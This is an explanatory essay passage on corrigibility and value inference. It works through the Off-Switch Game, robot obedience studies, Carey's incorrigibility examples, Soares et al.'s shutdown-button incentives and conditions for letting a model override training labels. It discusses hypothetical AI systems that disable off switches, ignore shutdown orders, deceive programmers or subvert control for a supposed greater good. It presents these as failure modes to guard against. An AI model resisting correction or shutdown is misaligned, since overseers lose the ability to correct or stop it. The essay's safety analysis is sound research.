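| Accurate replies | Mistakes length for accuracy | The accurate one |
| Long replies | Always picks what they want | The longer one |
| Short replies | Always picks the opposite of what they want | The shorter one |
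| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer reply out of habit | Either |

More observations of the same kind would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict every action. A preference for simple explanations would not help either, although it usually does in this sort of inference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanations in the last three rows need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The one in the first row has to specify how strong the bias is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer, though this is a conjecture and has not been proved. Any sensible explanation also has an about equally simple counterpart, in which the person wants the opposite and plans so as not to get it.

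To choose between explanations, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, because they judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. But those judgments vary between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

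A language model has an advantage over the observer in the proof because it was trained on a lot of what people write about their mistakes and regrets. It still needs a rule for which statements to treat as true. A developer might decide that a rater's choice after reading a fact-check counts for more than the rater's first choice. That rule is sensible, but no number of labels could prove it right, and the raters may have reason to object to it.

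Even perfectly rational behaviour can leave a person's aim uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. Suppose a guest is equally likely to be a vegetarian or to eat anything, and only one of the four dishes on a menu is vegetarian. A vegetarian always orders that dish, and somebody who eats anything orders it a quarter of the time. After seeing that order, an observer should put the probability that the guest is a vegetarian at 80%. The paper connects this kind of limit on an observer's certainty with a system's failure to accept correction.

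### The Off-Switch Game

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a model of one person and one robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to produce the most value for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what the person values.

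Suppose the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so asking yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the overseer gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, asking yields

0.6 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.2 − 2e.

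Asking the overseer is better than acting at once as long as e is below 0.4. If the overseer tossed a coin, asking would be worth 0.2, so the robot should ignore that overseer. The robot therefore has reason to defer only if the overseer's answer carries information about whether the action is good.

The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect overseer | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
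|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1% |

In each row, asking stops helping when the robot's confidence exceeds the overseer's accuracy. This is the odds rule with the overseer's error rate in place of the label noise rate p. In the game, however, the robot applies the rule to an order, instead of a developer applying it to training labels.

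The threshold also depends on the possible harm. If the action is good with probability 0.99 but a bad one loses 50 instead of 2, acting at once yields 1.48 and asking yields 1.98 − 2.48e. Asking is then better as long as the overseer is wrong less than about 20% of the time, rather than 1%. So a fallible overseer can be worth consulting about a rare disaster, provided the overseer errs no more often on disasters than on ordinary cases.

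Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The chance that this person allows an action worth U is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e here is the constant 2.718 and β measures how erratic the person is. With β = 1, the person misjudges an action worth +2 or −2 about 12% of the time. With β = 5, this rises to 40%, just enough to make asking pointless in the example. The team illustrates the problem with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car already has the information it needs, and the toddler's use of an off switch would add almost none. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

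Designers can't secure deference just by making a system very unsure of itself. In simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened a robot's incentive to wait, but more uncertainty than the evidence justified also made the robot less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What disobedience gains and when it fails

A system that always obeys can do no better than its orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a setting where a person orders an action at each step and the robot may do something else. The robot uses past orders to estimate what the person values. Its "autonomy advantage" is how much more value it produces, on average, than it would by following every order.

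"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Its eventual gain is larger when the person is more erratic, but it takes longer to reach that gain because erratic orders reveal less about the person's values.

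The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something that matters to the person. For example, a car might choose routes by time and cost when its passenger gets carsick on winding roads. Because the car's model doesn't include carsickness, each request for a slower, straighter road looks like a mistake, and the car overrules it. In simulations where the model lacked relevant features, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient at first, but it still reached the full advantage eventually.

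Milli and colleagues therefore added a trial period. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether some set of values in its model would make that order the best choice. If the model includes every relevant feature, nearly every order should make sense on its own. If many don't, the model is probably missing features, so the robot keeps obeying. This check produced better results than unrestricted autonomy when features were missing, and did not worsen results in the long run when none were. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

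Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that a shutdown command is most needed when the system's model is wrong, which is the case these proofs exclude. In one of the paper's games, an action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system count the −50 as +54. In 5% of games the error and the bad outcome coincide, and the system takes the action regardless of what the person says. These games subtract 2.5 from the average value per game, and the other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

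Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system weighs it like any other order, because the faulty system calculates that shutting down would lose 54. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it does something else. This gives 1 in the 90% of games without the error and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But the hard-coded rule fails if the system can find a way to never receive the command.

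The trial period has a similar weakness. Suppose the system's model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. During the trial, the person always orders the good one and the system's predictions are all correct, so it passes. Afterward, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the system will now ignore every shutdown order.

Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly flawed. The equivalent in training is a control that sets the trust weight w to zero regardless of the model's confidence or anyone's estimate of the noise rate, since those quantities are the most likely to be wrong when the developer needs the control.

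### Corrigibility and fully updated deference

A system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what this requires. The system must accept changes and shutdown, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

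Most goals give a system a reason to resist correction, because it will usually achieve less of its current goal if someone changes that goal or switches the system off. The philosopher Thornley describes the resulting engineering problem as designing a system that shuts down on command, doesn't try to prevent or cause the command, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Adjusting the rewards has not solved this. Soares and colleagues proved that a system can gain by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button if the reward for shutting down is too low, and by getting them to press it if the reward is too high. Setting the two rewards exactly equal removes both incentives in their simplest example, but Carey found that a slight benefit from avoiding the button, such as being able to reuse the button's parts, is enough to upset a simple version of that balance. Penalties for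 deception are no more reliable, because they give the system a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

In the Off-Switch Game, a robot that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to accept correction without any special reward for doing so. The objection is that learning removes the uncertainty. With the payoffs of +2 and −2, asking a perfect overseer instead of acting at once raises the expected payoff by 0.8 when the robot is 60% sure, but by only 0.02 when it is 99% sure. If the delay from each question lowers the payoff by 0.05, the robot should stop asking once its confidence passes 97.5%.

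A system that wants to serve people's true goals may do better by studying people until it has learned all it can, and then acting alone, than by letting them switch it off. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this problem, called "fully updated deference", as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to CHAI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell that favours uncertainty about goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted the possibility. The person's decision is the only source of information in their game, but they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide.

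A defender of the uncertainty approach can answer that a system which has really learned what people want no longer needs correcting. This is true if the system considered the true goal among its possibilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Asking people would make it more certain about the colour, but it would still be wrong about the paperclips. Soares and colleagues describe a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

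Preventing the system from learning about its goal would not help either. If the system could learn nothing about its goal from people's choices, it would have no reason to defer to them.

The dispute is therefore about whether designers can make a list of possibilities that includes the true one. A trust schedule has a smaller version of this problem when a picture shows something outside the classifier's list of classes. Further training can then make the model more confident even though the right answer isn't one of its options.

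### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec also cover how models should treat human control. Both documents describe the behaviour of a finished model rather than the weights in a training target, but they show how much independence the companies are prepared to allow.

Anthropic's *Being Broadly Safe*, the safety chapter of Claude's constitution, asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over being broadly ethical, and so over its own ethical judgment. This doesn't require blind obedience, even to Anthropic, but it rules out actively undermining people with the proper authority when they act as a check on an AI system, for instance by telling it to stop. The chapter ties this priority to "the current period of AI development", so the restriction reflects what people can verify now and might later change. The introduction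 to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, so a written commitment to accept correction doesn't prove that a model will do so.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the order of authority: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the revision also adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop the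 model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He objects that several principles already support the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples are little help with hard cases. Hard cases are the ones that matter here, because ranking judgment below oversight is easy when the two agree.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's New Constitution* reports a worry that, under Anthropic's approach, a model with long-term goals might decide to subvert human control for the greater good, whereas a model that only follows the day's instructions would have no such reason. In its revised text, OpenAI also asks for an understanding of human values, so the two companies differ less than the comment suggests. Both now want a model that can use its own judgment to disagree with people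 but still lets them have the final say.

### Three answers to the question

One answer is that a developer should override labels whenever doing so improves the expected results. In the X-ray audit, the model was right in 65% of disagreements, so always deferring to the radiologist would cause 300 extra errors for every 1,000 disagreements. Keeping a label can also harm people, and somebody has to answer for that decision. The results of Milli and colleagues support this view, since a system that always follows orders can't do better than the people who give them.

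The weakness of this position is that what is "expected" depends on somebody's model of the situation, and Carey's sign error shows that a faulty model can lead to complete confidence in the most harmful action. An audit by independent experts answers much of this objection when the label reports a fact. It doesn't help when the label reports a preference, because what people want is then the only standard for judging whether the override is an improvement.

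Others would forbid overrides without the overseers' consent. Overseers can refuse without knowing what is wrong with the model, so a refusal can protect against errors nobody has identified. Soares and colleagues consider this ability to correct a system so important that failing to secure it would be reason enough to abandon a project. People also have a claim to decide their own affairs, however well a model can predict their choices.

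Nobody can consider a million overrides one at a time. Overseers who tried would probably begin to approve whatever the model proposed, like the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind who followed an AI's mistaken verdicts. If the model is more capable than they are, they may also reject its best corrections. It is unclear whose consent counts. An annotator paid to label X-rays has no personal claim on the answer, while the patients have a good deal at stake but never saw the labels. Requiring consent becomes workable if the people responsible for the results agree to a rule in advance and can withdraw their consent at any time.

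A third position is to expand the model's permission to overrule its overseers in stages, as verification improves. The model might start with a trust weight of at most one half, which prevents overrides, then be allowed to override factual labels that experts can check, and later harder ones. Each stage would provide evidence for the next while mistakes still do little harm. This fits both Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of obedience for now and Anthropic's reference to the current period.

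But success at one stage may be weak evidence about the next. If experts check 300 overrides and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. That may be acceptable if a serious error wastes a few minutes of a doctor's time, but far too high if it kills a patient. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no serious error, and the result would apply only to cases like those in the sample. Soares and colleagues also warn that a system might behave as its programmers intend only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and a good record can't rule this out. The stages also become a formality if every success widens the model's permission to overrule and nothing narrows it.

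For factual labels, widening permission in stages is still the most defensible of the three, as long as each step depends on better verification rather than on a date or a more capable model. Better verification does not justify widening permission in the same way for preferences and decisions. It can show that a model predicts people's choices very accurately, but people have not consented just because a model predicts they would.

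### Conditions for permission

These arguments suggest what a permission to override should contain. Suppose the hospital is considering a schedule that changes labels on chest X-rays.

Someone with authority over the model's use has to consent before training starts. For diagnoses, that is probably the hospital's medical leadership, who answer for the harm a wrong label could cause. For labels that record what patients want, it is the patients. Consent has to be informed, so the hospital should know the model's average accuracy, how often it is right when it disagrees with the radiologist, and which errors would do the most harm.

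The permission should state which cases it covers. It might cover adult X-rays that the radiologist labeled "healthy", when the model gives "pneumonia" a probability above 0.95 and no treatment decision depends on the training label. Children's X-rays, changes from "pneumonia" to "healthy", and later versions of the model would need separate permission. This guards against the missing features that made the robots fail in Milli and colleagues' study, because it stops the model from overruling labels on cases that nobody has examined.

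No schedule should let a model overrule certain labels, such as those that teach it to stop when an authorised person tells it to. Letting its predictions outweigh those labels could teach it to carry on, which would make it harder for people to withdraw the permission the schedule gave it. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible system to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, and this exclusion follows from that requirement.

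The developer also needs to record every override, including the original label, the model's prediction and confidence, the model version and the rule that allowed the change. The developer can use this record to restore the original labels, and people who object to a normative assumption, such as giving more weight to a rater's second thoughts, can use it to find the labels that assumption changed.

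To reverse the permission, the developer needs a record, the independent control that sets w to zero, and a checkpoint from before the overrides began. Even then, a hospital that retrains a model can't undo a diagnosis the model has already missed, and nobody can recall copies of publicly released weights. The permission should therefore come up for review before any irreversible step, and it should lapse unless someone renews it.

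Finally, someone other than the model has to judge whether the overrides are working, since a model tends to approve its own mistakes and a second model may share them. The developer isn't fully independent either, because overrides are cheaper than expert labels and delays can be expensive. The hospital could appoint specialists who had no part in building the schedule, let them choose which overrides to examine, and give them the power to stop the schedule. Where no independent judge can yet tell good overrides from bad ones, the hospital has no basis for allowing overrides, even if the model would usually have been right.
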